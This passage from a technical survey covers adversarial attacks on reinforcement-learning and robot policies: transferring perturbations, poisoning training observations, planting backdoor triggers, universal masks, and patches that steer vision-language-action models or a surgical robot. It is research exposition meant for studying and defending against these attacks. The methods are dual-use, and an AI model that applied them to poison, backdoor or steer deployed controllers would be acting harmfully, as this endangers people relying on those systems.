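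L1 perturbations, which change a few pixels by a lot, were an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they did nearly as much damage when transferred across algorithms as they did with full access. The fake ball in Pong suggests why, since any competent player has to react to a bright spot that looks like a ball, whereas a faint change to every pixel may exploit details of a single network.

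Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares policies for a simulated hopping robot. Of the adversarial states found for a PPO policy, 98% also worked on an A2C policy, but only 13% of those found for the A2C policy worked on the PPO policy. An attacker can therefore infer little about one pair of replica and victim from a good transfer rate for another.

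### Why a chosen action is harder to transfer

The two-input victim from the section on iterative attacks can now serve as the replica. Let the real victim be identical except that the Q-value of "stay" rises by 6 per unit of $d_1$ instead of 5. On the replica, the perturbation (0.04, 0.3) makes "down" win by 0.02. On the victim, the same perturbation gives these values:

$$Q_{\text{up}} = 1 \qquad Q_{\text{stay}} = 1.04 \qquad Q_{\text{down}} = 1.02$$

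The victim stays still instead of moving down, so the perturbation transfers only as an untargeted attack. Aiming for a wider margin can make the targeted attack transfer too. At (0.04, 0.4), "down" reaches 1.12 and scores highest on both networks, although the attacker needs a budget a third larger.

Few studies directly measure whether targeted attacks transfer between policies. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), a survey of attacks on deep reinforcement learning, describes a study by Han and colleagues that included attacks aimed at a specific action. The victim defended a computer network, and the attacker falsified which machines appeared to be infected. Attacks made using replicas of the victim worked about as well as attacks made using its weights. But Han and colleagues judged success by whether the attacker compromised the critical servers, which could also happen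 if the victim took a wrong action other than the targeted one.

The CartPole experiments in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* avoid this ambiguity because the agent has only two actions. The attacker records the victim's states, actions and rewards, trains a replica on them, and computes FGSM perturbations with a step size of 0.01. The table gives the average number of time steps per 500-step episode on which a perturbation found on the replica also changed the victim's action.

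| Steps recorded | DQN victim | A2C victim | PPO2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175.1 | 156.4 | 173.9 |
| 2,500 | 78.2 | 151.5 | 113.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 74.7 |

At best, the attack transfers on about 35% of all steps. This figure understates how often perturbations transfer, because the other 65% include steps where FGSM found no perturbation even on the replica. With only two actions, any perturbation that changes the victim's action also produces the target action, so these counts are a poor guide to a game with 18 actions.

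The same replicas were much better at choosing when to attack. In a separate test that assumed every perturbation succeeds, attacks timed using replicas built from 1,000 recorded steps made the victims lose nearly all of their 500 points with about 6 to 11 perturbations per episode. The attack on the DQN needed about 10.6 perturbations per episode, but a replica of this quality produced only 3.3 successful ones.

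### What the attacker has to observe

A replica can predict the victim's actions well and still be a poor source of perturbations. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) trained a model on recordings of a victim's play, without access to the victim's training environment or knowledge of its training method. For DQN victims, the model predicted the next action with 97% accuracy in Pong and 86% in Space Invaders, but perturbations computed on the model often lowered the victim's score only slightly more than random noise did. A useful replica must also respond to changes in the pixels as the victim does, and recordings of normal play contain little evidence about those responses.

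Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier work should also have used random noise as the baseline. Hussenot and colleagues found noise much weaker than gradient attacks, but their attacks used the victim's weights. For transferred perturbations, a drop in return is weak evidence of an effective attack unless it is compared with the drop caused by random noise of the same size.

An attacker who can query the victim learns more. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, submit states to a DQN, read the Q-value of every action and train a replica to match them. For each state, the loss is the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities:

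$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Q/\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\hat Q)\big)$$

Here *Q* is the vector of the victim's Q-values, *Q̂* is the replica's, and τ is a temperature. When τ is very low, nearly all the probability goes to the victim's preferred action, so the replica learns little about how the other actions compare. A targeted attacker needs that information, so they should prefer a higher τ.

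In the TORCS driving simulator, these replicas produced more damaging perturbations than replicas trained separately in the same environment, even when their architecture differed from the victim's. Xiao and colleagues measured only the reward.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no replica of the victim. The attacker changes one pixel slightly up and then down, and uses the victim's two outputs to estimate the gradient for that pixel. An 84 by 84 image takes 14,112 queries. Sampling mainly the pixels near others with large gradients reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,100, which they still consider too slow for real time. The method would work equally well with a targeted loss and would avoid the transfer problem, because it estimates the victim's own gradient.

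*SEBA* queries the victim only while the attacker trains, not during the final attack. In training, the attacker repeatedly perturbs the victim's observations and learns from the actions and rewards that follow. On a simulated running task, this attack reduced the victim's reward to 1.61, compared with 150.72 under white-box PGD with the same pixel limit. Training against the victim can therefore make up for not having its weights, at least when the attacker only wants to lower its reward.

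Some recent attacks need much less access to the victim. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), the attacker records only the queues on its own approach to a junction and the signal phase the controller chose. It fits a replica to these pairs and later falsifies only its own queues to make the controller choose any phase other than the one it would have chosen. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* describes an attacker who trains a replica and searches for perturbations without querying the victim.

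### The policy induction attack step by step

Behzadan and Munir's attack targets a DQN while it trains. A DQN trains one copy of its network and uses a second copy, updated only at fixed intervals, to estimate the value of the next state. The attacker has to estimate how often the DQN updates the second copy.

Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the attacker's own reward, which gives the adversarial policy. The attacker also sets up a replica of the victim with random weights. The following cycle then repeats at every step:

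1. The attacker observes the victim's state, its action, the reward and the next state.
2. The attacker looks up the action that the adversarial policy would take in the next state.
3. Using the slower copy of the replica, JSMA computes a perturbation of the next state that gives this action the highest Q-value.
4. The replica trains on the altered data.
5. The victim receives the perturbed state, chooses its next action from it and stores it in memory for training.

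The replica trains alongside the victim on the victim's experience, which should help attacks transfer from the replica to the victim. However, the two networks start from different random weights, and each samples its own batches from replay memory.

### What the victim learns from the altered data

Suppose the victim takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and then sees the perturbed next state *s*′ + δ. Training moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

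$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s'+\delta,\, a')$$

where *Q̂* is now the victim's slower copy. The perturbation changes which action attains the maximum. But the formula uses only the size of the maximum and discards the identity of the action. The update also applies to the action the victim has just taken, whatever the attacker wanted.

In an invented example, the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and the attacker wants "down" in the next state.

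| Perturbation of the next state | *Q̂* for up, stay, down | Training target for the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.792 |
| Raises "down" | 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.891 |
| Lowers "up" and "stay" | 0.45, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.495 |

Both perturbations make "down" the best action in the next state, but neither resulting update teaches the victim to move down. The first update raises the victim's estimate of its previous action's value, and the second lowers it.

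Behzadan and Munir argue that if the attacker minimises the squared difference between *y* and *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for some action *a*′, training will push the victim towards *a*′ in state *s*. But a small difference means only that the Q-value of *a*′ already agrees with the data, and another action can still have a higher Q-value.

To teach the victim a target action *a*† in state *s*, the attacker must make it look better than every alternative *b*:

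$$r(s,a^{\dagger}) + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s'_{\dagger}+\delta_{\dagger},\, a') \;>\; r(s,b) + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s'_b+\delta_b,\, a')$$

*s*′<sub>†</sub> and *s*′<sub>*b*</sub> are the states that follow the two actions. The attacker therefore needs to make the next state look valuable after the target action and poor after any other. If the target action's value starts 0.1 lower, these two changes must differ by more than 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101. The published algorithm does not do this, because it computes the perturbation from the next state and the action wanted there, without checking whether the victim has just taken the target action. Adding that check would be simple. The victim must also try the target action often enough to learn its apparent value, which random exploration early in training should ensure.

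The attack can still control the victim's behaviour while it runs. If the perturbation transfers, the victim takes the action the attacker chose in the perturbed state, unless it is exploring. But the attacker cannot change the score. When the induced action loses a point, the victim receives −1 and learns a lower Q-value for that action in that perturbed state. Successful attacks therefore train the victim to resist the perturbation, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones.

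A fixed perturbation rule would be even weaker. If it turned every true state into its own false state, the victim would be playing the same game with different observations and could in principle learn to play it equally well. This attack avoids that only because its perturbations change as the replica changes.

DQNs can recover from weaker attacks of this kind. Behzadan and Munir's survey describes later tests on Pong and Breakout in which an attacker used FGSM to perturb a randomly chosen share of observations, starting when the victim was close to its best performance. Victims recovered when the share was 20% or 40%, but not when it was 80% or 100%. The survey attributes recovery to the victim having enough perturbed examples in memory to learn from them. More perturbed examples did not always help, though, since victims failed to recover when every example was perturbed.

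A victim that takes the attacker's chosen actions throughout training may still behave differently once the attack stops. For the change in policy to last, the victim must also take those actions on clean observations. What it learned from perturbed observations will carry over only if its network responds similarly to clean ones, and the attack is designed to find perturbations that make the responses differ.

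### The result on Pong

Behzadan and Munir gave the attacker a reward exactly opposite to the game score, so the adversarial policy was optimized to lose. The victim's reward quickly fell below that of an unattacked DQN, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment. In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir call the outcome an "always-losing policy" and say that reaching it took almost as many training steps as a normal agent needs to reach its best performance.

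This is good evidence that an attacker without the weights can ruin training, but weak evidence that the victim learned the adversarial policy. The attacked agent was compared only with an unattacked one, and an untargeted attack or large random noise might have produced the same curve. Showing that the victim learned the policy would require measuring how often its actions match the policy's, preferably on clean frames after training, or using a more specific goal than losing, such as Tretschk and colleagues' centre hits.

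*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) makes the missing measurement for an attack that alters rewards during training. Its target policies also come from training on a modified reward, such as one that makes a simulated cheetah run backwards. The experiments measure how far the victim's policy differs from the target in each episode and the total size of the changes to the reward.

### Poisoning observations by gradient alignment

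In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) alter training observations so that the victim learns to take a target action in one state chosen by the attacker. The victim plays normally in all other states. The attacker does not change actions or rewards.

Write *L*<sub>train</sub> for the victim's ordinary training loss and *L*<sub>adv</sub> for the cross-entropy loss of the target action in the chosen state. A small training step of size η changes the weights θ by −η∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*<sub>train</sub>, and therefore changes the attacker's loss by about

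$$\Delta L_{\text{adv}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, an ordinary training step also makes the target action more likely. The attacker uses PGD to perturb a share of the observations to minimize the angle between the gradients. These gradients are with respect to the weights, rather than the pixels as in earlier sections.

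The victims trained with PPO, which discards old experience, so the attacker had to compute new perturbations throughout training. In Seaquest, clean agents in the selected state chose "up-right-fire" 71.92% of the time, "left" 0.10%, and "down" 0.05%. The table shows the results of altering 25% of the training observations, averaged over ten agents per target. Clean agents averaged 1,696 points.

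| Target action | Probability at ε = 1/255 | Return | Probability at ε = 8/255 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.36% | 1,126 | 92.51% | 948 |
| Down | 30.09% | 951 | 65.55% | 858 |
| Up-right | 76.33% | 1,979 | 88.00% | 2,139 |
| Down-left | 78.64% | 927 | 85.34% | 842 |

These probabilities measure control directly, so they are much stronger evidence of a learned target action than the Pong result. However, the attack lowered returns for three of the four targets, which could make it easier to detect. It did not lower returns for "up-right", probably because that action differs from the agents' usual choice only in not firing.

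In a second experiment, the victim learned to take the target action whenever a faint pattern of vertical lines covered a quarter of the screen. With 5% of the training observations altered, agents playing Breakout took the target action with 97% to nearly 100% probability in 1,024 arbitrary states that contained the pattern. The attacker still has to display the pattern to trigger the attack.

Both experiments required the victim's current weights. When Foley and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separate Breakout agent, the victim took the target action 0% of the time for all four targets, even with every training observation altered at ε = 8/255. In each case it took one of the wrong actions 100% of the time. This is the clearest test here of transferring a chosen action. Foley and colleagues suspect that the two agents had different starting weights and were at different stages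 of training, and they suggest using many replicas at once. Transfer may be especially hard for this method because it has to match gradients over the weights, and the same weight can have different roles in two networks.

### Targeted training attacks since 2025

Several newer attacks plant a backdoor, so the victim takes a target action when it sees a trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The attacker usually controls more than the observations. *UNIDOOR* (2025) adds the trigger to the state, sometimes replaces the action, and gives a positive reward if the action matches the target and a negative one if it doesn't. The reward therefore favours the target action directly, which solves the problem with the 2017 attack. *TooBadRL* (2025) describes an attacker who periodically overrides the victim's choice with the target action, so the victim's memory contains examples of the trigger followed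 by that action.

The attack in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) adds a loss for the target action to the victim's training. An attacker who can alter the training loss has far more control than one who can only intercept frames. The attack poisons only a small share of steps, choosing those where the action was much better or worse than expected, because these steps influence the policy most. The target actions include turning left, stopping and driving straight towards an obstacle.

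Attacking through observations alone is easier if the attacker doesn't need the victim to take a particular action. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the attacker randomly swaps states during training, so the victim learns false rules about where its actions lead. The victim ends up with a policy suited to an environment that doesn't exist, but the attacker hasn't chosen which actions the victim will take.

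*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) targets a chosen action by changing only observations, and its poisoning step does not use the victim's weights. The victim learns by copying recorded demonstrations, which are pairs of an observation and an expert's action. The attacker finds pairs where the expert took the target action and adds a small patch of pixels to those observations, so that the victim learns to associate the patch with the action. The method works because the demonstrations label every observation with the correct action, which a DQN's training data does not.

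## Perturbations computed in advance, from games to robots

An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every frame has to finish before the next frame arrives. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, or 16.7 milliseconds per frame. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and colleagues subtract the victim's response time, which leaves 16.3 milliseconds to attack a DQN playing Pong.

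FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds, which is easily within this limit, but it could not make a DQN copy another player's actions. PGD is more accurate, but 20 steps at the same speed would take about 26 milliseconds. One way to avoid this delay is to do the slow computation before the game starts.

### One perturbation for every frame

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every input, whatever the input shows. Tekgul and colleagues compute one in four steps:

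1. Copy the victim's weights and record one episode of its play.
2. Keep the states where the victim's preferences between actions are stronger than average.
3. Go through these states with the current pattern, which starts at zero. Wherever the pattern leaves the victim's action unchanged, use DeepFool to find a small addition that changes it, then cut the total back to the budget.
4. Stop when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the states, or after a set number of passes.

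They built two versions. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in a state, and UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. They also adapted OSFW, an earlier attack that averages gradients over the first states of a game and adds the resulting pattern to the remaining states. Their version, OSFW(U), computes the pattern from a recorded game instead. The table gives the times for the DQN playing Pong.

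| Attack | Computation before the game | Computation during the game |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 1.3 ms for every state |
| OSFW | none | 5.3 s, once per game |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms for every state |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms for every state |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms for every state |

The game advances about 100 states on average while OSFW computes its pattern, so the attacker has to pause the game or start late. The three precomputed attacks only have to add their stored patterns to the frame.

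Precomputing the pattern made the attack somewhat weaker. FGSM did the most damage at small budgets, but Tekgul and colleagues found that UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every test on three Atari games once ε reached 0.004. At ε = 0.01, all the attacks ruined the performance of every agent except a PPO agent playing Freeway. None of the attacks was targeted, and a single fixed pattern could not make an agent follow a target policy, because the target action changes from step to step.

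### One mask per action

In 2019, Hussenot and colleagues computed a separate pattern, which they call a mask, in advance for each action, so a game with 18 actions needs only 18 masks. During the game, the attacker finds the action that the target policy would take and adds the mask for that action to the newest frame.

Each mask has to work on any frame the victim might see. To find the mask δ<sub>*a*</sub> for action *a*, the attacker solves

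$$\min_{\delta_a}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_T\big(a \mid o_{i-3}+u_1,\; o_{i-2}+u_2,\; o_{i-1}+u_3,\; o_i+\delta_a\big) + \alpha\,\lVert\delta_a\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here *o<sub>i</sub>* is the newest frame and π<sub>*T*</sub> is the softmax of the victim's Q-values at a temperature of 0.1. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the chosen action, averaged over many recorded states. The second term penalizes the mask's size, weighted by α.

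The noise terms *u* stand in for earlier attacks. When the attacker perturbs a frame, the three frames before it in the victim's memory already contain masks, but the attacker can't know in advance which ones. Hussenot and colleagues therefore add random noise of up to 50 grey levels to those frames during the optimisation, so that the new mask works whatever they contain.

The recorded states come from 25 episodes played by the victim and 25 played by the agent it is supposed to copy. Both sets are needed in principle because a victim that starts to play like the other agent under a successful attack will see the frames that agent normally sees.

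The test was the same as for their per-observation attacks, with Rainbow supplying the target actions for a DQN. More than 95% of the DQN's actions matched Rainbow's in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, and its returns reached Rainbow's level.

### Why a mask has to be larger

The masks were much larger than the perturbations from iterative attacks. In one example for Space Invaders, the largest change to a pixel was 75 grey levels and the L2 length was 352.6. Iterative attacks on that game needed a limit of only about 1.5 grey levels per pixel, which allows an L2 length of at most 126. The mask is close to zero over most of the screen, and changing 22 pixels by 75 levels each would give about the same L2 length. Hussenot and colleagues argue that a person could play equally well with the masks on the screen, but they did not test this.

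An invented example with two inputs shows where the extra size comes from. Suppose the target action trails the preferred one by 0.1 in two different frames. In frame A, the target gains $d_1 + d_2$ on its rival, and in frame B it gains $d_1 - d_2$. An attacker who can treat each frame separately needs a budget of just over 0.05, by raising both inputs in frame A and by raising one and lowering the other in frame B. A mask has to satisfy both conditions at once:

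$$d_1 + d_2 > 0.1 \qquad\qquad d_1 - d_2 > 0.1$$

Adding them gives $d_1 > 0.1$, so the mask needs twice the budget. Because $d_2$ helps in one frame and hurts in the other, the mask can use only the effects that the two frames share. If the target gains $d_2 - d_1$ in another frame C, no mask can work for all three, because B and C need opposite changes. The Atari results therefore show that a trained DQN responds to some patterns in nearly the same way whatever else is on the screen.

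The 2019 method also penalized large masks but set no hard limit on their size. In *CopyCAT*, a 2020 revision of the paper, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin added an L-infinity limit, dropped the noise terms and recorded only the victim's own play, 10,000 frames in all. The masks worked even better, with more than 99% of actions matching and returns equal to Rainbow's. A limit of 0.04 on the 0–1 scale, or about 10 grey levels, was enough. That is far below 75 levels but still about seven times what the iterative attacks needed.

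With the new limit, a mask can even have a smaller L2 norm than an FGSM perturbation. At a limit of 0.03, one mask had an L2 norm of 0.78, while FGSM's would be 2.52, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full 0.03. FGSM produced the target action on at most about 75% of steps in Space Invaders, and the victim's return never reached Rainbow's.

A high action match did not guarantee the target behaviour here either. With one setting, the masks produced the target action 85% of the time, but the return was still lower than Rainbow's.

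Hussenot and colleagues also made masks without using the victim's weights. They trained 100 candidate masks for each action on four replicas, then queried the victim to find which worked best. This worked on Air Raid, though less well than with the weights, and they call the result preliminary. They also conclude that an untrained network is easier to fool than a trained one, which conflicts with the 2019 paper, where their per-observation attacks needed larger budgets on untrained networks.

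### When the action is a list of numbers

A robot's policy usually outputs a vector, such as one command for each joint. Nearly every perturbation changes this vector slightly, so counting changed actions no longer says anything. There is also no list of scores in which the attacker could raise one above the others. The attacker instead chooses a target vector *a*† and tries to bring the output close to it, using a regression loss:

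$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \lVert \pi(s+\delta) - a^{\dagger} \rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad \text{success if } \lVert \pi(s+\delta) - a^{\dagger} \rVert \le \tau$$

The tolerance τ plays the same role as a classifier's decision boundary. An attacker who cares more about a direction of motion than an exact command can set *a*† to π(*s*) + *b*, where *b* is a fixed offset, such as slightly more upward wrist rotation. The target then changes with the victim's own action.

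FGSM and PGD run on this loss without other changes, but they can now overshoot. Suppose a perturbation moves one joint by $3d_1 + d_2$ and another by $3d_1 - d_2$, and the attacker wants both joints to move by 0.3. The solution is $d_1 = 0.1$ and $d_2 = 0$. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM raises $d_1$ by the full 0.3, and both joints move by 0.9, three times the intended motion. Overshooting matters less when attacking a classifier, because a perturbation that goes too far past the boundary usually still produces the target label. PGD can correct an overshoot in later steps if its steps are small. This may partly explain why FGSM hit far fewer targets than PGD on the walking robot Ant in the tests by Ali and colleagues.

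Some targets also require larger perturbations than others. To move the first joint up by 0.3 and the second down by 0.3, the attacker needs $d_2 = 0.3$, three times the budget for moving both joints up. In the linear approximation, the attacker can move joint *j* alone by at most ε times the L1 norm of its gradient, and may be unable to move several joints to their targets at once even if it could move each one there separately.

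Matches by chance are much rarer than in a game. If each of seven joint commands can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1 for each, a random command matches a typical target about once in ten million tries. The relevant baseline is again how often the victim's own command was already within the tolerance of the target.

A tolerance on each step can still understate the attacker's control, because an error of 1 millimetre per step adds up to 5 centimetres after 50 steps if the policy does not correct it. The tolerance can also overstate control, because the policy may correct the arm's drift once it shows up in the observations.

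The choice of loss also matters. For their continuous tasks, Tekgul and colleagues attacked two simulated walking robots trained with PPO by lowering the output of the value network. That network helps train the policy but does not choose the actions, so lowering its output may not change what the robot does. The attacks needed an ε of at least 0.2 to be effective, and Tekgul and colleagues suggest attacking the policy's output instead. The attacks with learned plans, including PA-AD and the two-stage attack, were effective against similar robots at smaller budgets.

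### Policies that denoise their actions

Most recent attacks on robot arms target policies trained by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. These policies have no Q-values, so the attacker cannot use them to pick the worst action. Researchers measure the attacks by counting failed tasks instead of lost reward. FGSM and PGD still apply because the policies are differentiable.

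One widely used design, Diffusion Policy, starts from random numbers and turns them into an action in several steps. At each step, a network looks at the camera image and predicts which part of the current numbers is noise, and the policy removes some of it. In training, the network sees a demonstrated action *a* mixed with known noise *z*, and learns to minimise

$$L(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\,\lVert z - \hat z_\theta(s,\, a^{k},\, k) \rVert_2^2$$

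where *a<sup>k</sup>* is the noisy action at step *k* and *ẑ*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's prediction.

An attacker can compute gradients through the whole chain of steps, which is slow, or attack this training loss directly. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, looking for a perturbation that maximizes the loss for the demonstrated actions. They did not test a targeted version, which would replace *a* with the attacker's action *a*† and minimize the loss, so that the network removes noise as if *a*† were the correct action.

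The random starting numbers are another difficulty for a targeted attacker, because the same image can lead to different actions and a perturbation has to work for most starting points. But the policy plans several actions from one image and carries out some of them before processing a new image. One successful perturbation can therefore control several steps, which also gives the attacker more time to prepare the next perturbation.

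Kalra and colleagues compared Diffusion Policy with four other imitation methods on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to lift a cube, move a can into a bin, or fit a square nut onto a rod. For each policy, they computed one universal perturbation, limited to 0.0625 per pixel, and added it to the images from both cameras. The table shows the share of 150 attempts that succeeded without and with the attack.

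| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC (predicts the action directly) | 97% to 7% | 76% to 0% | 50% to 0% |
| LSTM-GMM (adds memory and a mixture of possible actions) | 95% to 0% | 90% to 5% | 51% to 0% |
| IBC (searches for the action with the best score) | 76% to 69% | 2% to 1% | 0% to 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% to 47% | 97% to 0% | 96% to 1% |
| VQ-BET (predicts codes that stand for actions) | 100% to 41% | 97% to 1% | 59% to 2% |

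Only the Lift results suggest that IBC is robust, because the policy could hardly do the other two tasks even without the attack. Diffusion Policy kept about half its success on Lift and almost none on the harder tasks, where a small error is enough to cause failure.

These perturbations, which had no target action, often depended on the victim's exact weights. On Lift, a Vanilla BC policy still had a 77% success rate under a perturbation computed for a separately trained copy. But on Square, perturbations computed for Diffusion Policy cut the success rate of Vanilla BC to 4% and of VQ-BET to 22%, compared with 64% and 68% under random noise.

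### Steering a surgical robot

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested both kinds of attack on a physical robot, a research version of the da Vinci surgical system. The robot performed two subtasks on artificial tissue, debridement (here, picking up a piece of foam and dropping it in a container) and suturing. In telesurgery, a surgeon supervises the robot over a network, and the attacker alters the camera images in transit.

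All three policies learned from demonstrations by an experienced operator. ACT predicts a series of actions directly. Diffusion Policy and π<sub>0</sub>, a model that also takes written instructions, start from noise and refine it into actions. A disruptive attack pushes the action as far as possible from what it would have been. A steering attack uses the regression loss above, with the victim's own action plus an offset as the target.

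Jin and colleagues compared a universal perturbation, PGD and their own photometric attack. In the photometric attack, a small network trained in advance computes a perturbation for each image in a single pass. The perturbation has no strict limit per pixel, but a penalty pushes it to look like a change in brightness, contrast or gamma. The table shows the results of the steering attacks on debridement. Each cell gives the share of ten trials that the robot completed, followed by how far the chosen joint's movement shifted in the chosen direction, as a percentage of its original action.

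| Attack | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π<sub>0</sub> | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 70% | – |
| Universal | 80%, +0.2% | 50%, +0.7% | 30%, +0.7% | 0.1 ms |
| PGD | 20%, +0.8% | 0%, −1.1% | 0%, −0.6% | 87 ms to 5 s |
| Photometric | 10%, +4.6% | 0%, +1.9% | 0%, +3.1% | 4 to 14 ms |

PGD stopped Diffusion Policy and π<sub>0</sub> from ever finishing the task, but on average it moved the joint slightly in the wrong direction. Counting failed tasks therefore doesn't show whether an attack steered the robot as intended. Only these two policies had negative shifts, and only these two start from random noise. The shifts may be negative because PGD fitted its perturbation to one random starting point and the robot then used another, but the experiment did not test this.

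The universal perturbation shifted the joint in the chosen direction for all three policies, but by less than 1%. The photometric attack shifted it further, by 1.9% to 4.6% per step. Jin and colleagues show that these small shifts can accumulate until the arm is visibly off course. In suturing, where the tissue resists the instrument, the shift was at most 0.7%. The comparison favours the photometric attack, which could change the images more. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its debridement images scored 0.83 to 0.90, while those of the other two attacks scored 0.94 to 0.97.

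In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of disruptive attacks and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds on average, because its computation slowed the video down. They took 5.2 seconds to notice the photometric attack, by which time the instrument was 43 millimetres off its normal path, and 6.3 seconds to notice the universal one. Across all 620 physical trials, task success fell by an average of 61%.

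### Actions as tokens

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs robot commands. Many of these models are built on language models, which produce text as a series of tokens, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary. To fit this format, designers divide each command's range into intervals and give every interval its own token. The model then assigns a probability to each token, as a classifier does to each label.

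This brings back the cross-entropy loss. If the target action consists of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>† to *y<sub>m</sub>*†, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_i^{\dagger} \mid s+\delta,\, \text{instruction},\, y_1^{\dagger},\dots,y_{i-1}^{\dagger}\big)$$

Each step of the sum is an ordinary targeted attack on a classifier, but all *m* have to succeed with the same perturbation. If each token matched its target 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven tokens of a seven-token action would match only 48% of the time.

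That count can be too strict, because neighbouring tokens stand for nearly the same movement. Cross-entropy treats a token one interval from the target and a token at the other end of the range as equally wrong. An attacker who wants a particular movement rather than particular tokens could convert the tokens back into numbers and measure their distance from the target.

*FreezeVLA* (2025) describes an attack that targets a single token, one that ends the series of commands or tells the robot to stop. The perturbed image is meant to produce this token whatever instruction the robot receives, so the perturbation has to be universal over instructions instead of images.

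### Patches in front of the camera

An attacker can avoid both the time limit and the need to intercept the video by putting a printed patch where the camera will see it. The patch can have any colours but covers only part of the image. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed patches that distort the model's internal representation of the scene and its match with the instruction. These patches made simulated robots fail much more often, but were not designed to cause a specific action.

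*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does use a target action, such as staying still or moving forward. Its attack, DURA, is also designed to make the patch look like an ordinary picture. DURA adds noise to a normal image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise in small steps. After each step, the attacker adjusts the picture slightly to lower the loss for the target action, averaged over many scenes and instructions so that one patch works for all of them.

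An attacker who has the victim's weights uses the cross-entropy of the target tokens as the loss. Without the weights, the attacker sees only the resulting movement, so the loss is its squared distance from the target. To estimate how to change the picture, the attacker then tries 2,048 random variations of it and moves away from those with a high loss. A complete patch takes 100 such rounds, or 204,800 queries. At ten queries a second, this would take nearly six hours, all before the attack begins.

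The attacked models were OpenVLA and π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, which output tokens and learned from demonstrations. The table shows their failure rates on simulated tasks, averaged over four task sets. TMA is a targeted patch attack from 2025.

| Patch | OpenVLA | π<sub>0</sub>-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| TMA, with the weights | 99.8% | 58.0% |
| DURA, with the weights | 100% | 100% |
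| TMA, adapted to work from queries | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA, from queries | 86.0% | 100% |

The ordinary picture is the right baseline because it also blocks part of the view. Compared with it, the adapted version of TMA had almost no additional effect on OpenVLA. DURA had a much larger effect. In tests of different patch sizes, its patch caused 77% of tasks to fail when it covered 2% of the image and 99% when it covered 5%.

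These figures, which Han and colleagues call attack success rates, count any failure, even if the robot did something other than the target action. The relevant measure for control is attack precision, the share of steps on which the robot's action matches the target, which they describe as high for DURA. They label some results "physical", but those tests also took place in simulation. The label means that the attacker computed the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained with recordings of real robots, so these tests measure transfer between two versions of the model. Without the weights, DURA still caused 79.3% of tasks to fail.

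They also tried printed patches on a real Franka robot arm that had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is better evidence than a failure rate that the patch produced the chosen action, because the arm's behaviour changed with the patch within a single run, but it covers only one task. Staying still is also easy to produce with a fixed patch, since the target action never changes. To lead the arm through a sequence of movements, an attacker would need a different patch for each one, like the masks for Atari, and a way to switch between them in front of the camera.

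## Policies trained to resist, and what can be certified

Most of the victims so far learned from clean observations, but agents can also be trained on perturbed ones. Kos and Song tried this in 2017 with an A3C agent playing Pong. They trained the agent until it played well, then continued training while adding random noise or untargeted FGSM perturbations to every frame. Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

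The retrained agent resisted FGSM if its training included enough noise or a large enough perturbation, even at budgets much larger or smaller than the one it had trained on. Kos and Song warned that optimisation-based attacks might still succeed, but considered them very slow to run against an agent. That slowness offers less protection when masks are computed in advance, as in the previous section.

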